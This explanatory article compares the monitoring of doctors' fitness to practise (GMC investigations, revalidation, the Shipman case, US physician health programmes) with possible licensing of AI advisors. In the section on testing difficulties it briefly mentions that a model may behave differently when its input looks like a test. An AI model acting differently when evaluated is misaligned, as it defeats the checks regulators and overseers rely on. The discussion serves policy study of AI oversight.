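# Monitoring AI advisors the way doctors and lawyers are monitored for fitness to practise

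## What fitness to practise means, and why it is proposed for AI

Fitness to practise is a professional's ability to practise safely and to keep public confidence in the profession. This definition comes from *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026), the yearly statistics of the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. The term concerns whether people who have already qualified should go on working, and on what terms. American state medical boards and the bodies that license lawyers consider the same question under other names. Since 2025, some health-policy researchers have proposed asking it about artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, because these now give people individual medical and legal advice.

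### What a licence does

A licence is legal permission to practise, which a regulator can limit, suspend or withdraw. Some acts are reserved for licence holders. For UK doctors, these include writing prescriptions, signing death certificates and recommending compulsory mental health treatment, according to the General Medical Council's *Registration and licensing requirements*. For lawyers, reserved acts include representing a client in most courts. A doctor can stay on the UK medical register without a licence. The General Medical Council's *The licence to practise* explains that such registration shows good standing but gives no permission to treat anyone.

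Licences differ in scope of practice, meaning the tasks, patients or clients, and degree of independence they cover. A physician assistant in the United States may do much of what a doctor does, but under an agreement with a supervising doctor. A regulator can also narrow the scope of one person's licence.

Before granting a licence, regulators test competence, meaning the knowledge and skill to do the work to an acceptable standard. The test measures competence at one moment, and competence fades. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023), a narrative review, found converging evidence that doctors further from their training tend to do worse on knowledge tests and to give poorer care. This is partly because they forget, but standards of care also change, and doctors in specialised clinics stop seeing whole classes of patient.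 Doctors also get poor feedback, since they may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Experience can also bias their judgment. In one study the review describes, doctors whose patient had bled severely on the blood thinner warfarin were about 20% less likely to prescribe it to suitable patients for at least a year afterwards.

Miranda, Pereira-Silva and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of the decline in *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Physicians in General Medical Knowledge*. They collected 221,574 answers from 17,144 doctors in four European countries to questions from national medical exams. Doctors at least 40 years out of medical school scored lower than those in their first ten years, by 4 percentage points in Spain (45% against 49%) and by 10 in Portugal (50% against 60%). The researchers work for the company whose app presented the questions. They compared different doctors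 at one time rather than the same doctors over decades, so some of the gap may come from what each generation learned. The questions came from exams that young doctors sit to enter specialist training, which favours recent graduates over specialists who have not used much of the material for decades.

No entry exam, however good, can catch an addiction that begins at 45 or a fraud that nobody has yet committed.

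### Incompetence, illness, misconduct and error

When a patient or client is harmed, the cause may be the practitioner's lack of competence, ill health or misconduct, or a single error. People often confuse these causes, although each calls for different evidence and a different response.

*Part V Fitness to Practise and Medical Ethics* (2015), the relevant part of the British Medical Act 1983, gives the only reasons for which a doctor's fitness to practise can count as "impaired". They are misconduct, deficient professional performance, a criminal conviction or caution, adverse physical or mental health, insufficient English, and a finding of impairment by another health or social care regulator. A single error is not one of the listed reasons. Impairment in this wide sense is any state that makes a licensed professional unfit to practise without restriction.

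Lack of competence is a persistent shortfall, and proving it takes more than one bad outcome. The deputy High Court judge Supperstone (2010), in *Pugsley v General Medical Council*, adopted an earlier court's test, under which deficient performance is "unacceptably low" and, save in exceptional circumstances, shows in "a fair sample of the doctor's work". The GMC began looking into the surgeon Wilfred Pugsley in 2005, after a complaint from the son of a patient who had died. The coroner and the GMC's case examiner later made clear that Pugsley was not to blame for that death. By then, however, assessors had tested Pugsley's knowledge and skills, reviewed samples of the surgeon's work, and reported deficiencies in cardiac and general surgery. A panel found Pugsley's fitness to practise impaired and imposed 13 conditions, including a bar on elective cardiac surgery except as an assistant under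 direct supervision. Pugsley appealed against the finding of impairment but did not contest the conditions if that finding stood.

Ill health matters only if it affects the work. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Policy on Physician Illness and Impairment*, which guides the American boards, states that illness is not in itself impairment. The federation uses "impairment" more narrowly than British law does, to mean an inability to practise safely because of illness or injury. Its example is a tremor, which could severely impair a surgeon but not impair a psychiatrist at all. With treatment, a doctor may no longer be impaired even though the diagnosis remains. The Medical Act makes a similar allowance. If a doctor's only problem is health, a panel can suspend the doctor, eventually indefinitely, but cannot strike them off.

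Misconduct is behaviour that falls seriously short of professional standards, however skilled the person is. Typical examples are dishonesty, violence and sexual relationships with patients. The General Medical Council reports that misconduct, criminal convictions or both featured in over 90% of the cases that reached a tribunal in 2025. That figure does not measure how common incompetence and illness are among doctors, because tribunals hear only the most serious and disputed cases, and a doctor who accepts restrictions or treatment may never appear before one.

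A single error usually proves none of these things. Under the test Supperstone adopted, one instance of negligent treatment is unlikely to amount to deficient performance "unless very serious indeed". *Single clinical incidents no longer a concern for the GMC*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, explains that everyone makes mistakes, and that a regulator has little prospect of showing a continuing concern when a doctor has reflected on a one-off mistake and changed.

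That reasoning depends on fitness to practise being concerned with future risk. The General Medical Council's *Decision making principles in fitness to practise (Doctors)* (2023) tell decision makers to assess the risk that a doctor poses now, not the risk at the time of the events. Past harm is evidence about future harm, and the aim is not to punish. A tribunal can therefore find serious misconduct and still decide that a doctor's fitness to practise is not impaired. One tribunal did so in the case of a consultant anaesthetist who admitted leaving an anaesthetised patient and engaging in sexual activity while out of the operating theatre. It issued a warning, and the GMC's appeal failed, according to Chambers' *GMC v Anjum*, an account by the doctor's own lawyers. However, the GMC may act even after a doctor has put the problem right if the behaviour is grave enough to damage trust in the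 profession.

### The four jobs of a continuing regime

A regime that monitors practitioners after they enter the profession has four jobs: checking everyone at intervals, investigating concerns, restricting or treating the people it finds unfit, and keeping a record that others can see.

Only periodic checks reach practitioners nobody has complained about. In the UK, for example, the General Medical Council normally reconfirms each doctor's licence every five years, a process called revalidation, using evidence that includes regular appraisals at work. These checks have to be light because they cover everyone.

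An investigation can go deeper, but something has to trigger it, such as a complaint, an employer's referral, a police report or sometimes a doctor's own admission. Investigators also need a way to get evidence from people who are unwilling to give it. The Medical Act lets the GMC demand relevant documents from employers and other third parties, and go to court if they have not complied within 14 days.

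If the concern proves justified, a British panel can attach conditions to a doctor's registration for up to three years at a time, suspend it for up to twelve months at a time, or erase the doctor's name from the register. American states also run or recognise physician health programs, which arrange treatment and long-term monitoring for doctors with addiction or other illness, often in confidence and as an alternative to discipline.

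The record lets people outside the regulator act on the results of the other three jobs. The Medical Act requires the GMC to publish findings of impairment, warnings and the restrictions that doctors have agreed to, though it may withhold confidential health details. A hospital can then learn that an applicant must not operate unsupervised. Regulators also depend on one another's records. British law treats a foreign regulator's finding of impairment as a ground for action, but the GMC can use that ground only if it learns of the finding.

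### What an AI advisor is made of

An AI advisor is a deployed AI system that gives people individual advice of the kind a licensed professional gives, or acts on that advice itself. It has several layers, which different organisations often control, although it looks like a single thing to the user.

An AI advisor is built on a model, the trained program that generates the answers. The developer is the company that builds the model. Standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, accompany every conversation and set the advisor's role and limits. Tools let the model take actions such as searching a database, reading a patient's record or sending a prescription to a pharmacy. The product is the app or website through which people use the advisor, including its warnings and its checks on who may use it. The deployer is the organisation that offers the product to users.

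The assistant that Miranda and colleagues compared with doctors is a simple medical example. OpenAI developed its model, GPT-4-turbo, which has long been superseded. Its instructions were to act as a physician, talk to other doctors informally, and justify each answer briefly. The product was an app for doctors. The deployer, the Portuguese company Tonic Easy Medical, did not alter the model itself.

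In a legal example, a housing charity might offer tenants a chat service using a general-purpose model rented from a developer. The charity instructs the model to advise only on housing law and to refer anyone with a court date to a solicitor. It also connects the model to a database of legislation and a tool that drafts letters to landlords. If the database fell a month behind a change in the law, the advisor could start giving tenants the wrong notice period, even though the model and its instructions had not changed. The fault would lie in the database, which the developer does not maintain and the charity may not either.

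### Approving a product, supervising a practitioner

Regulators already oversee medical software, using an approach developed for medical devices rather than for doctors. A manufacturer states what the product is for and supplies evidence that it does that safely, and the regulator approves it for that use. Regulators still collect reports of harm and review significant changes after approval, but they make the main decision at one point in time, about one defined product. A practitioner's licence, by contrast, belongs to a person whose knowledge, health and conduct will change over a career of perhaps forty years, and supervision exists to follow those changes.

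The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). A program that sorts lung lesions into high and low risk has one purpose, and its maker can measure how often it is right. But a general-purpose model may explain a blood test in one conversation and suggest an antibiotic dose in the next, and good results on one task are weak evidence of how well it does the other.

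Responsibility is also harder to assign. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute Penn LDI, points out that one company may build a product's foundation, a second may fine-tune it and others may add plug-ins, with no clear regulatory accountability among them. For these reasons, Bressman and colleagues propose licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians.

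Any form of oversight faces two difficulties that have no close equivalent among human professionals. One is that an AI advisor can change overnight. A model update is any change to the model, its instructions or its tools that can change the advice it gives, and it can reach every user at once. A doctor's competence usually declines over years and affects that doctor's own patients. After an update, the advisor that passed last month's tests may in effect be a different advisor, and a deployer that rents its model may not have chosen the change. Performance can also shift while the model stays the same, because users, data or surroundings change. Engineers call this drift. Rules written for devices fit these changes poorly. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, observes that such rules were written with static products in mind.

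The other difficulty is that tests miss some failures. According to *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, a generative model can give different answers to the same input and tends to state them all with the same assurance. A correct answer during an examination therefore does not guarantee a correct answer to the same question later. Real users also describe their problems in ways that no examiner anticipated, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

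Examiners of human candidates also see only a sample, but their problem is milder because they know from long experience that people who reason well in an exam mostly reason well outside it. Lovén (2026) argues in an opinion essay, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, that AI breaks this link between competent-looking output and underlying competence, because plausible work has become much easier to produce than to verify. If that is right, a licensing body can infer less from an AI advisor's high exam score than from the same score earned by a doctor or a lawyer.

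## The General Medical Council: investigations and five-yearly revalidation

The GMC investigates a doctor when someone raises a concern, and it revalidates practising doctors every five years. An investigation can end a doctor's career, but most doctors are never investigated.

### How a concern becomes a case

Anyone can raise a concern about a doctor with the General Medical Council (GMC). The GMC assessed 13,465 concerns in 2025, according to its yearly statistics, and members of the public raised 80% of them. People whose job carries a duty to protect the public, such as police officers and hospital managers, raised 552, of which only 190 came from employers. Other sources included patient groups, individual health professionals and doctors who reported themselves. The GMC must also consider concerns it comes across in the press.

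The first stage is triage. Staff consider whether the information bears on the doctor's fitness to practise, how serious it is, whether a hospital or another body would handle it better, and whether they need to know more before deciding. They make no finding about the doctor, who normally does not yet know about the concern. In 2025 they closed 11,679 concerns at this stage and another 291 after passing them to the doctor's employer or responsible officer, the senior doctor who oversees appraisals and concerns in an organisation. They sent 941 straight to a full investigation.

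The remaining 554 went to a provisional enquiry, a limited search for facts to establish whether a full investigation is necessary. At this stage the GMC tells the doctor and the employer. It closed 467 of these enquiries and turned 56 into full investigations, while 31 were still open when it compiled the figures. Across triage as a whole, the GMC closed 12,146 concerns and opened 997 full investigations.

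Investigators then collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports. They can also have the doctor's health, performance or English assessed, as they did with Wilfred Pugsley's surgical skills. If the police or a coroner is already investigating the same events, the GMC usually waits for the result unless it sees an immediate risk. The GMC shows the doctor the evidence and asks for comments.

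Two case examiners, one medically qualified and one lay, read the file and decide whether to close the case, give advice, issue a warning, agree undertakings or refer the doctor to a tribunal. Undertakings are promises about future practice, such as retraining or giving up a procedure. A doctor who rejects undertakings goes to a tribunal, as 13 did in 2025. A doctor who rejects a warning can contest it before the GMC's Investigation Committee, which upheld seven warnings that year and dropped six cases. A senior GMC official can refer some criminal convictions directly to a tribunal, bypassing the case examiners.

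### Interim orders and tribunals

Investigations can take a long time, and some risks need to be addressed sooner. At any stage the GMC can refer a doctor to an interim orders tribunal, which may impose conditions or a suspension temporarily. The tribunal considers the danger to patients, to the doctor and to public confidence if the doctor keeps working without restriction, but does not decide whether the allegations are true. It usually sits in private because the allegations are unproven. A tribunal reviews each order about every six months.

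The GMC needs less evidence to ask for an interim order than a tribunal needs to impose one. The High Court confirmed this when it rejected a doctor's challenge to a second referral, according to *High Court clarifies threshold for GMC interim orders referrals* (Fitness to Practise News, 2026). In 2025, interim tribunals restricted or suspended the doctor in 284 of 350 cases.

The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service runs full tribunal hearings separately from the GMC's investigators. The tribunal first decides which alleged facts are true, on the balance of probabilities. It then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired at the time of the hearing and, if so, what to do. Either the doctor or the GMC can appeal to the courts. The GMC has had this power since 2016 and has won around seven in ten of its concluded appeals. More than 40% of its appeals concerned sexual misconduct.

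The table gives the General Medical Council's counts for each stage in 2025, when the register held 410,566 doctors.

| Stage | Decisions in 2025 | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, including provisional enquiries | 13,465 | 12,146 closed; 291 passed to an employer or responsible officer; 997 full investigations; 31 pending |
| Case examiners | 679 | 309 no action; 16 advice; 110 warnings; 60 undertakings; 184 referred to a tribunal |
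| Interim orders tribunals | 350 | 229 conditions; 55 suspensions; 66 no order |
| Medical practitioners tribunals | 160 | 48 erased from the register; 68 suspended; 7 conditions; 1 impaired but no action; 11 not impaired but warned; 23 not impaired; 2 voluntary erasures |

These figures are for decisions made in one calendar year, rather than for one group of doctors followed from complaint to verdict. A doctor can appear several times, and most tribunal cases began in an earlier year. Calculating the true share of concerns that end in a hearing would require following each concern to its end. The 160 hearings equal 1.2% of the 13,465 concerns, but concerns rose by 25% in 2025 alone, so most of that year's hearings came from a smaller intake. The same hearings equal 1.6% of the 10,031 triage decisions of 2023.

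The GMC's press release shows how easily the stages are confused. In it, the chief executive, Charlie Massey, put the cases in which "action is required" at 3% of registered doctors in 2025. That is roughly the number of concerns triaged divided by the number of doctors, and the GMC closed nine in ten of those concerns. There was about one full investigation for every 400 doctors, and about one erasure for every 8,600.

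Triage also sends a smaller share of concerns to full investigation, about 7% in 2025 compared with about 13% in 2020. The General Medical Council attributes the fall partly to better early assessment. It also says that it receives many concerns a hospital should deal with, because people are often unsure where to complain. Both explanations are plausible, but the figures can't show whether triage closes the right cases. Nobody investigates a closed concern further unless another one follows, so the statistics don't distinguish mistaken closures from correct ones.

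### Why so few cases concern poor performance

More than 90% of the tribunal cases in 2025 involved misconduct or convictions, so fewer than 16 of the 160 hearings can have rested only on poor performance, ill health or another ground. That is fewer than one hearing for every 25,000 registered doctors. Doctors' knowledge declines over a career, so it is hard to believe that so few perform badly enough to need attention.

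Part of the gap comes from how the GMC classifies cases. Misconduct can include gross negligence and other serious failures in patient care, so some misconduct cases are about clinical work. Other doctors who perform poorly accept undertakings, and employers handle many cases themselves, which the GMC encourages.

However, all of these routes depend on somebody noticing the problem, and poor performance is harder to notice than misconduct. The victim of an assault knows that it happened, and a conviction leaves a court record. A doctor whose diagnostic skill is declining causes scattered bad outcomes, each of which may have an innocent explanation. A patient whose cancer the doctor missed may never learn that an earlier diagnosis was possible. Even when somebody complains, a finding of deficient performance normally requires a fair sample of the doctor's work, which is slow and expensive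 to assemble.

Hospitals can spot a pattern in a doctor's work more easily than patients can, because they hold audit results, incident reports and colleagues' opinions, but employers raised only 1.4% of concerns in 2025. GMC researchers analysed ten years of cases and found that outcomes were most closely associated with criminal convictions, the type and severity of the allegation, and the source of the referral (Fitness to Practise News, *GMC research finds case characteristics, not protected characteristics, most closely linked*, 2026). An employer can send a file of evidence, while a patient may have only one bad experience to describe, which could explain part of the link between source and outcome.

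The same research found no reliable independent link between outcomes and protected characteristics such as ethnicity or sex. In the unadjusted figures for 2025, Black doctors made up 7.3% of the register but 13.8% of tribunal outcomes, and men made up half the register but 77% of those outcomes. If the research is right, these differences mostly reflect the kinds of case that reach the GMC and who refers them. However, a study of cases already referred cannot show whether employers and patients are equally ready to report every group of doctors.

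A regulator of AI advisors that relied on complaints would have the same difficulty detecting poor performance. People struggle to recognise mistakes in fluent advice, and unlike hospital patients, they may have no other professional nearby to notice them.

### Ill health as a separate ground, and the reform of the law

The Medical Act 1983 still governs these procedures, but the government intends to replace it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) sets out a draft General Medical Council Order. The order would reduce the Act's six grounds of impairment to three: the doctor cannot provide care to a sufficient standard, has committed misconduct, or "is adversely affected by a physical or mental health condition". Under a separate rule, doctors with serious criminal convictions would be automatically removed from the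 register.

The third ground, health, is contentious. Ministers had earlier planned only two broad categories, under which a regulator would treat illness as a possible reason for inadequate care. Several organisations asked for health to stay separate, and the department agreed. It reasoned that a separate ground lets the GMC handle sick doctors with compassion, and that without one the GMC might be unable to assess the continuing risk from a doctor's condition.

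In its response to the consultation, the GMC (2026) argues that a health ground lets it act before a patient comes to harm. Without one, it would have to accuse an ill doctor of misconduct or substandard care, and the doctor might then stop cooperating. Doctors' organisations largely agree. In *Reform the GMC to protect patients and doctors*, the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, supports the separate health ground. *Reforming the GMC*, by Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, adds that many doctors under investigation are already unwell and that the investigation often makes them worse.

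Two other regulators object, and they have a direct interest because the order will be a template for their own legislation. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (2026) argues that it is kinder to ask whether illness affects someone's ability to provide care. The Health and Care Professions Council (2026), which regulates 15 other professions, reads the draft as allowing a regulator to find a professional impaired solely for having a condition, even one that has no effect on their practice. It wants the order to require a link between the condition and the ability to provide safe and effective care.

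The two sides are closer than they appear, since neither wants a regulator to act against a doctor whose illness is well controlled and harmless to patients. The draft says only that fitness to practise "may" be impaired on health grounds, so a case examiner or panel would still have to decide whether it was. But the HCPC is right that the draft leaves the essential requirement to guidance and good sense. The HCPC's amendment would restrict the GMC little, because the GMC could still act before harm occurred if the wording covered illnesses likely to affect care as well as those that already have. The GMC's worry about cooperation is harder to address by redrafting, because it concerns how doctors feel when they are accused. The GMC can already pause an investigation while a doctor seeks treatment, and it usually resolves cases that are only about health without a tribunal.

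Reducing the number of grounds also affects cases of poor performance. The GMC would prefer to keep all six grounds, which the courts have interpreted over many years. It fears that the new wording will create uncertainty about its power to protect the public in cases of clinical performance, poor English and criminal conduct. Performance cases are already rare and difficult to prove, and a period of legal argument over what "a sufficient standard" means could make them rarer.

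The draft would also let case examiners impose conditions, suspend a doctor or remove one from the register if the doctor accepted both the finding of impairment and the penalty. Today only a tribunal can do those things. If the doctor did not reply to the proposal within a set period of at least 28 days, the case examiner could impose the penalty anyway. The GMC opposes findings of impairment without the doctor's acceptance and wants a clear right to a hearing in such cases. The draft would also abolish the rule that normally stops the GMC from investigating events more than five years old, which would help where a pattern of harm emerges slowly.

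The reform has been delayed. The Department of Health and Social Care extended the first consultation by four weeks, to 21 July 2026, and the GMC expected the order to go before the legislatures that autumn. But doctors' groups objected to how the consultation had presented proposals to keep and extend the GMC's power to appeal against tribunal decisions. In July the government moved to consult again on that power, according to the campaigning group Doctors' Association UK, which described the move as a U-turn (DAUK, 2026). The department's second consultation, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), opened on 3 December 2026 and closes on 11 February 2027. It covers a revised draft of the order and asks specifically about oversight of fitness to practise decisions. The Westminster and Scottish parliaments must then approve the order, and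 the GMC must consult on detailed rules before most of it can take effect.

### How revalidation works

Revalidation began in December 2012. Its main component is the annual appraisal, a confidential discussion between a doctor and a trained appraiser, who is usually another doctor. They review the doctor's whole practice, including private work, and agree a plan for the coming year. The doctor also makes declarations about health and probity.

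For these meetings the doctor must collect six kinds of supporting information, which the GMC's guidance on appraisal lists:

- continuing professional development, such as courses and reading
- quality improvement activity, such as an audit of the doctor's own results
- significant events, meaning incidents that harmed a patient or could have done
- feedback from patients
- feedback from colleagues
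- compliments and complaints.

Doctors must collect formal feedback from patients and colleagues at least once in each five-year cycle, and they discuss most of the other items every year. The guidance puts more weight on what a doctor learned from the information than on how much of it there is. An audit with poor results does not count against a doctor who has responded to it well.

The responsible officer, rather than the appraiser, makes the first decision on whether the doctor passes. Regulations made in 2010 require each organisation that employs or contracts with doctors to appoint a responsible officer, who is often a hospital's medical director. Responsible officers see the outputs of appraisals and the organisation's own information, such as complaints, incident reports and any local investigation. When a doctor's revalidation date approaches, the responsible officer sends the GMC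 one of three recommendations.

A positive recommendation states that the doctor is up to date and fit to practise. A deferral is a request for more time because information is missing or a local inquiry is still under way, and the doctor keeps the licence in the meantime. A notice of non-engagement reports that the doctor has failed to take part without good reason, and can lead the GMC to withdraw the licence. The GMC makes the final decision in every case.

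None of the three recommendations is a judgement that a doctor is unfit to practise. A responsible officer with serious concerns must raise them with the GMC at once through the fitness to practise process, rather than wait for the revalidation date. Doctors can therefore lose their licence through revalidation for refusing to take part, but not for practising badly, which should lead to an investigation instead. The scheme relies on appraisers and responsible officers to notice weak doctors during the five-year cycle.

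Doctors in training follow the same cycle, but the yearly review of their training replaces the ordinary appraisal. Doctors with no connection to an organisation that has a responsible officer must send evidence to the GMC themselves and may have to sit a written test. Doctors who are registered without a licence do not revalidate.

The draft order would largely keep this system but rename it periodic assessment. It would abolish the separate licence, so every registered doctor would have to undergo assessment unless their registration carried a complete restriction on practice. At present the GMC can withdraw the licence of a doctor who does not revalidate and leave the doctor's name on the register. The GMC expects that under the order it could remove from the register both doctors who do not engage and doctors who cannot show that they meet the standards. The second power would make it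 possible, at least in law, for a doctor who takes part in revalidation to fail it.

### Shipman and the purpose of revalidation

The GMC had accepted the principle of revalidation by early 1999, after a scandal over the deaths of children who had heart surgery in Bristol. Revalidation then became a national issue because of Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, who murdered patients over more than two decades, mostly by injecting them with the opioid diamorphine. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000. A public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith later identified 215 victims and estimated the total at about 250.

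The existing safeguards had failed repeatedly. In 1976 a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions to obtain pethidine, an opioid he was addicted to. The GMC learned of the conviction but sent only a warning letter, and Shipman returned to practice. In March 1998 a neighbouring doctor, Linda Reynolds, told the coroner that Shipman's patients were dying at a suspicious rate. The police found nothing and closed their inquiry, and Shipman killed three more people. The murders ended only after he forged a will in the name of his last victim, Kathleen Grundy, whose daughter, a solicitor, recognised it as a fake.

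Many patients admired Shipman, and an assessment based on patient feedback, evidence of continuing education and a conversation with a colleague might well have raised no concerns. But in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that a statistical test of death rates, updated with each new death, could have raised an alarm years before his arrest. Such a test needs good data on every doctor, though, and it will also flag some innocent ones, such as a doctor who looks after a large nursing home.

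When the Shipman Inquiry published its fifth report, *Safeguarding Patients*, in December 2004, the GMC was preparing to launch revalidation the following April. Smith objected that the planned scheme would not do what the law required, because Parliament had defined revalidation as an evaluation of a doctor's fitness to practise. The GMC's first plans had included a local panel that would examine a folder of evidence about each doctor, but it had since moved to a simpler model. Most doctors would now qualify by completing their appraisals in an organisation with adequate systems for checking the quality of care. Appraisal was meant to help doctors develop, and appraisers did not judge doctors against a standard. Smith therefore reasoned that a record of five completed appraisals did not show that a doctor was fit to practise.

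The government postponed the launch and asked the chief medical officer for England, Liam Donaldson, to review the plans. The scheme that began eight years later met part of the objection. Responsible officers have a legal duty to draw on evidence from outside the appraisal, and the GMC specifies what information doctors must bring. But revalidation still relies mainly on appraisal, and the doctor chooses much of what the appraiser sees. Nobody routinely tests the doctor's knowledge or reviews a random sample of patient records, as GMC assessors do when they investigate a doctor's performance.

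### Whether revalidation finds unfit doctors

The GMC commissioned the largest evaluation from UMbRELLA, a group of universities and other bodies that Julian Archer led from Plymouth University. The group published its final report, *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation*, in 2018. The researchers analysed the GMC's records of revalidation decisions and surveyed doctors, responsible officers and patient representatives. They also interviewed doctors and appraisers and studied appraisals. More than 26,000 doctors answered the main survey, but they were a minority of those invited and may have held stronger views than the rest.

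The evaluation found that revalidation had made annual appraisal much more widespread and consistent, but it was less clear that appraisal changed what doctors did. Fewer than half of the doctors surveyed said they had changed their practice, behaviour or learning because of their latest appraisal.

Responsible officers deferred women more often than men, younger doctors more often than older ones, and doctors from ethnic minorities more often than white doctors. Deferral is supposed to be a neutral act, and some of the gap arises because doctors who have been on maternity leave or moved between short contracts often lack a full set of appraisals or patient feedback. The pattern still suggests that revalidation partly measures how settled a doctor's working life is rather than their fitness to practise.

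UMbRELLA also examined whether employers referred fewer doctors to the GMC, as they should have if revalidation helped them spot problems earlier and resolve them locally. The researchers found no statistical evidence of this. Revalidation may still detect problems, because better detection would increase referrals while earlier local action would reduce them, and the two effects could cancel out. However, if a scheme that covers every practising doctor in the country finds many who are unfit, it should have some measurable effect on the figures, and nobody has yet shown one.

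Responsible officers gave a more favourable account. For *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* (2017), Walshe, Boyd and colleagues invited 595 of them to complete a survey and received 374 replies. Respondents reported that revalidation had strengthened appraisal and their organisations' oversight of quality, and had some effect on clinical practice. The researchers concluded that the main gains so far were in systems for improving quality and managing poor performance. The respondents run the scheme, and they reported better procedures more than better care. But they can still tell whether their hospital has gained a way to deal with a struggling surgeon.

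Revalidation could also remove weak doctors without any formal decision, if those who expected trouble chose to retire. Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues tested this idea in *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (2019). They identified 19,334 consultants (senior hospital doctors) working in English NHS hospitals in the year to March 2009 and followed them through hospital records until March 2015. They counted a consultant as having left when the records showed no further NHS clinical activity.

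The researchers used hazard ratios to compare the rates at which doctors left before and after revalidation began. A hazard ratio of 2 means that doctors still working at a given moment leave at twice the rate of those in the comparison group. Consultants awaiting their first revalidation left at 2.33 times the rate before the policy (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 2.57). Those who had received a positive recommendation left at 1.85 times the earlier rate (1.65 to 2.06).

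The team then asked whether the consultants who left had been worse doctors. They compared deaths within 30 days of treatment among leavers' and stayers' patients, before and after the policy, adjusting for how ill the patients had been. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference. Revalidation appears to have led experienced consultants to leave the health service, but not particularly those whose patients did worse.

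Both halves of that conclusion have weaknesses. Revalidation applied to every consultant, so the study had no unaffected comparison group, and other changes in the same years, such as lower tax limits on large pensions, also gave senior doctors reasons to retire. The fall from 2.33 to 1.85 after a positive recommendation is better evidence of an effect, because pension rules did not depend on whether a doctor had revalidated. But doctors who already planned to retire may not have bothered to revalidate first. Mortality is also a crude measure of quality, because in many specialties few patients die whatever the doctor does. A consultant in one of them could be careless, rude or out of date without affecting the death rate. The study makes it unlikely that revalidation drove out a large group of dangerous doctors, but it could easily have missed a small group.

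Supporters of appraisal argue instead that it helps with problems that would never become a GMC case, or would become one only much later. A family doctor whose partners have retired may be working twelve-hour days, sleeping badly and drinking more, though no patient has complained yet. The appraisal may be the only hour in the year when a colleague asks about this, and it can lead to occupational health support or a smaller workload. After a pause in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the organisers relaunched appraisal with less paperwork and more attention to doctors' wellbeing.

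This defence is credible, and the usual measures would miss the benefit, because a doctor who gets help early is not referred. But it supports appraisal as a way of keeping doctors well, whereas Parliament prescribed an evaluation of their fitness. It also depends on doctors discussing their mistakes and their health candidly, which they will do only if they trust that the notes will not become evidence against them. The Department of Health and Social Care accepts this argument in its draft order, which would bar the GMC from demanding a doctor's reflective material for fitness to practise purposes. The protection should make the conversations more honest, but it would also keep some of the most informative evidence about a doctor from investigators.

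## Physician health programs: treatment, testing and return to work

Physician health programs in the United States, like appraisal in the UK, depend on doctors being candid. They usually offer an addicted or ill doctor treatment and monitoring instead of discipline, because a doctor who hides an addiction can endanger patients.

The programmes began in the 1970s as groups of volunteer doctors who helped their colleagues. A 1973 report from the American Medical Association had drawn attention to a "conspiracy of silence" around alcoholism and drug dependence in the profession. According to *The opioid‐impaired provider*, an article calling for national guidance, the report helped people see impairment as an illness needing rehabilitation rather than a disciplinary matter. Almost every state now has a programme, and most also take dentists and other health workers. Lawyers have comparable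 assistance programmes.

### From referral to return to work

*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 904 doctors who entered 16 physician health programmes between 1995 and 2001. A case usually began when colleagues, a hospital or the licensing board referred a doctor whose drinking or drug use worried them. Doctors can also refer themselves, but few in this group came without pressure. A licensing board, hospital, insurer or other agency formally required 55% of the doctors to enter. The rest came at the urging of relatives, colleagues or employers, under an implied threat of formal action.

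The programme arranges an evaluation and, if this confirms a problem, draws up a contract that the doctor signs. Treatment comes first, and outside providers deliver it. In the study, 78% of doctors entered a residential centre, for 72 days on average, and then attended outpatient sessions for a recommended six to nine months. The others went straight to outpatient care. Nearly all the treatment followed the twelve-step approach of Alcoholics Anonymous, which aims at total abstinence. Addiction medication was rare. Only one doctor received methadone, and 6% received naltrexone.

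Doctors who did well could return to work under supervision about six months after treatment began. Monitoring typically lasted five years. Doctors had to phone the programme each workday to find out whether it had randomly chosen that day for a test. Tests came about four times a month at first and later once or twice a month. Staff watched doctors produce about three-quarters of the urine samples, and laboratories checked the samples for around 20 substances. Programme monitors also visited workplaces unannounced. Some programmes ask an employer or colleague to report on the doctor's fitness at work.

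The average programme looked after about 70 doctors and cost $521,000 a year to run. A charge of about $23 added to every doctor's licence fee covered most of this. Treatment cost another $5,000 to $40,000 per doctor, which health insurance and the doctors themselves usually paid.

A positive test rarely ended a doctor's career immediately. Programmes typically re-evaluated the doctor, intensified treatment or tested more often. After a first relapse, 42% of programmes also reported the doctor to the licensing board, a hospital or another body, and a further 16% began confidential probation. After a second relapse, programmes almost always made a formal report to the board, which could limit the doctor's practice, restrict prescribing, or suspend or revoke the licence.

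### Confidentiality in exchange for compliance

Olufemi, Merlo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring outcomes of substance use disorder among healthcare professionals in Utah* that participants who keep to Utah's agreement avoid a disciplinary report to the licensing board and keep their privacy. A doctor who breaks the agreement risks being reported and losing that privacy. The programme cannot suspend a licence, so its authority depends on what the board might do if the doctor were reported.

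This protection matters most to doctors who enter a program before the board knows about them. Once a board has opened a case, it can require a doctor to participate as a condition of keeping the licence, and it then knows who is taking part.

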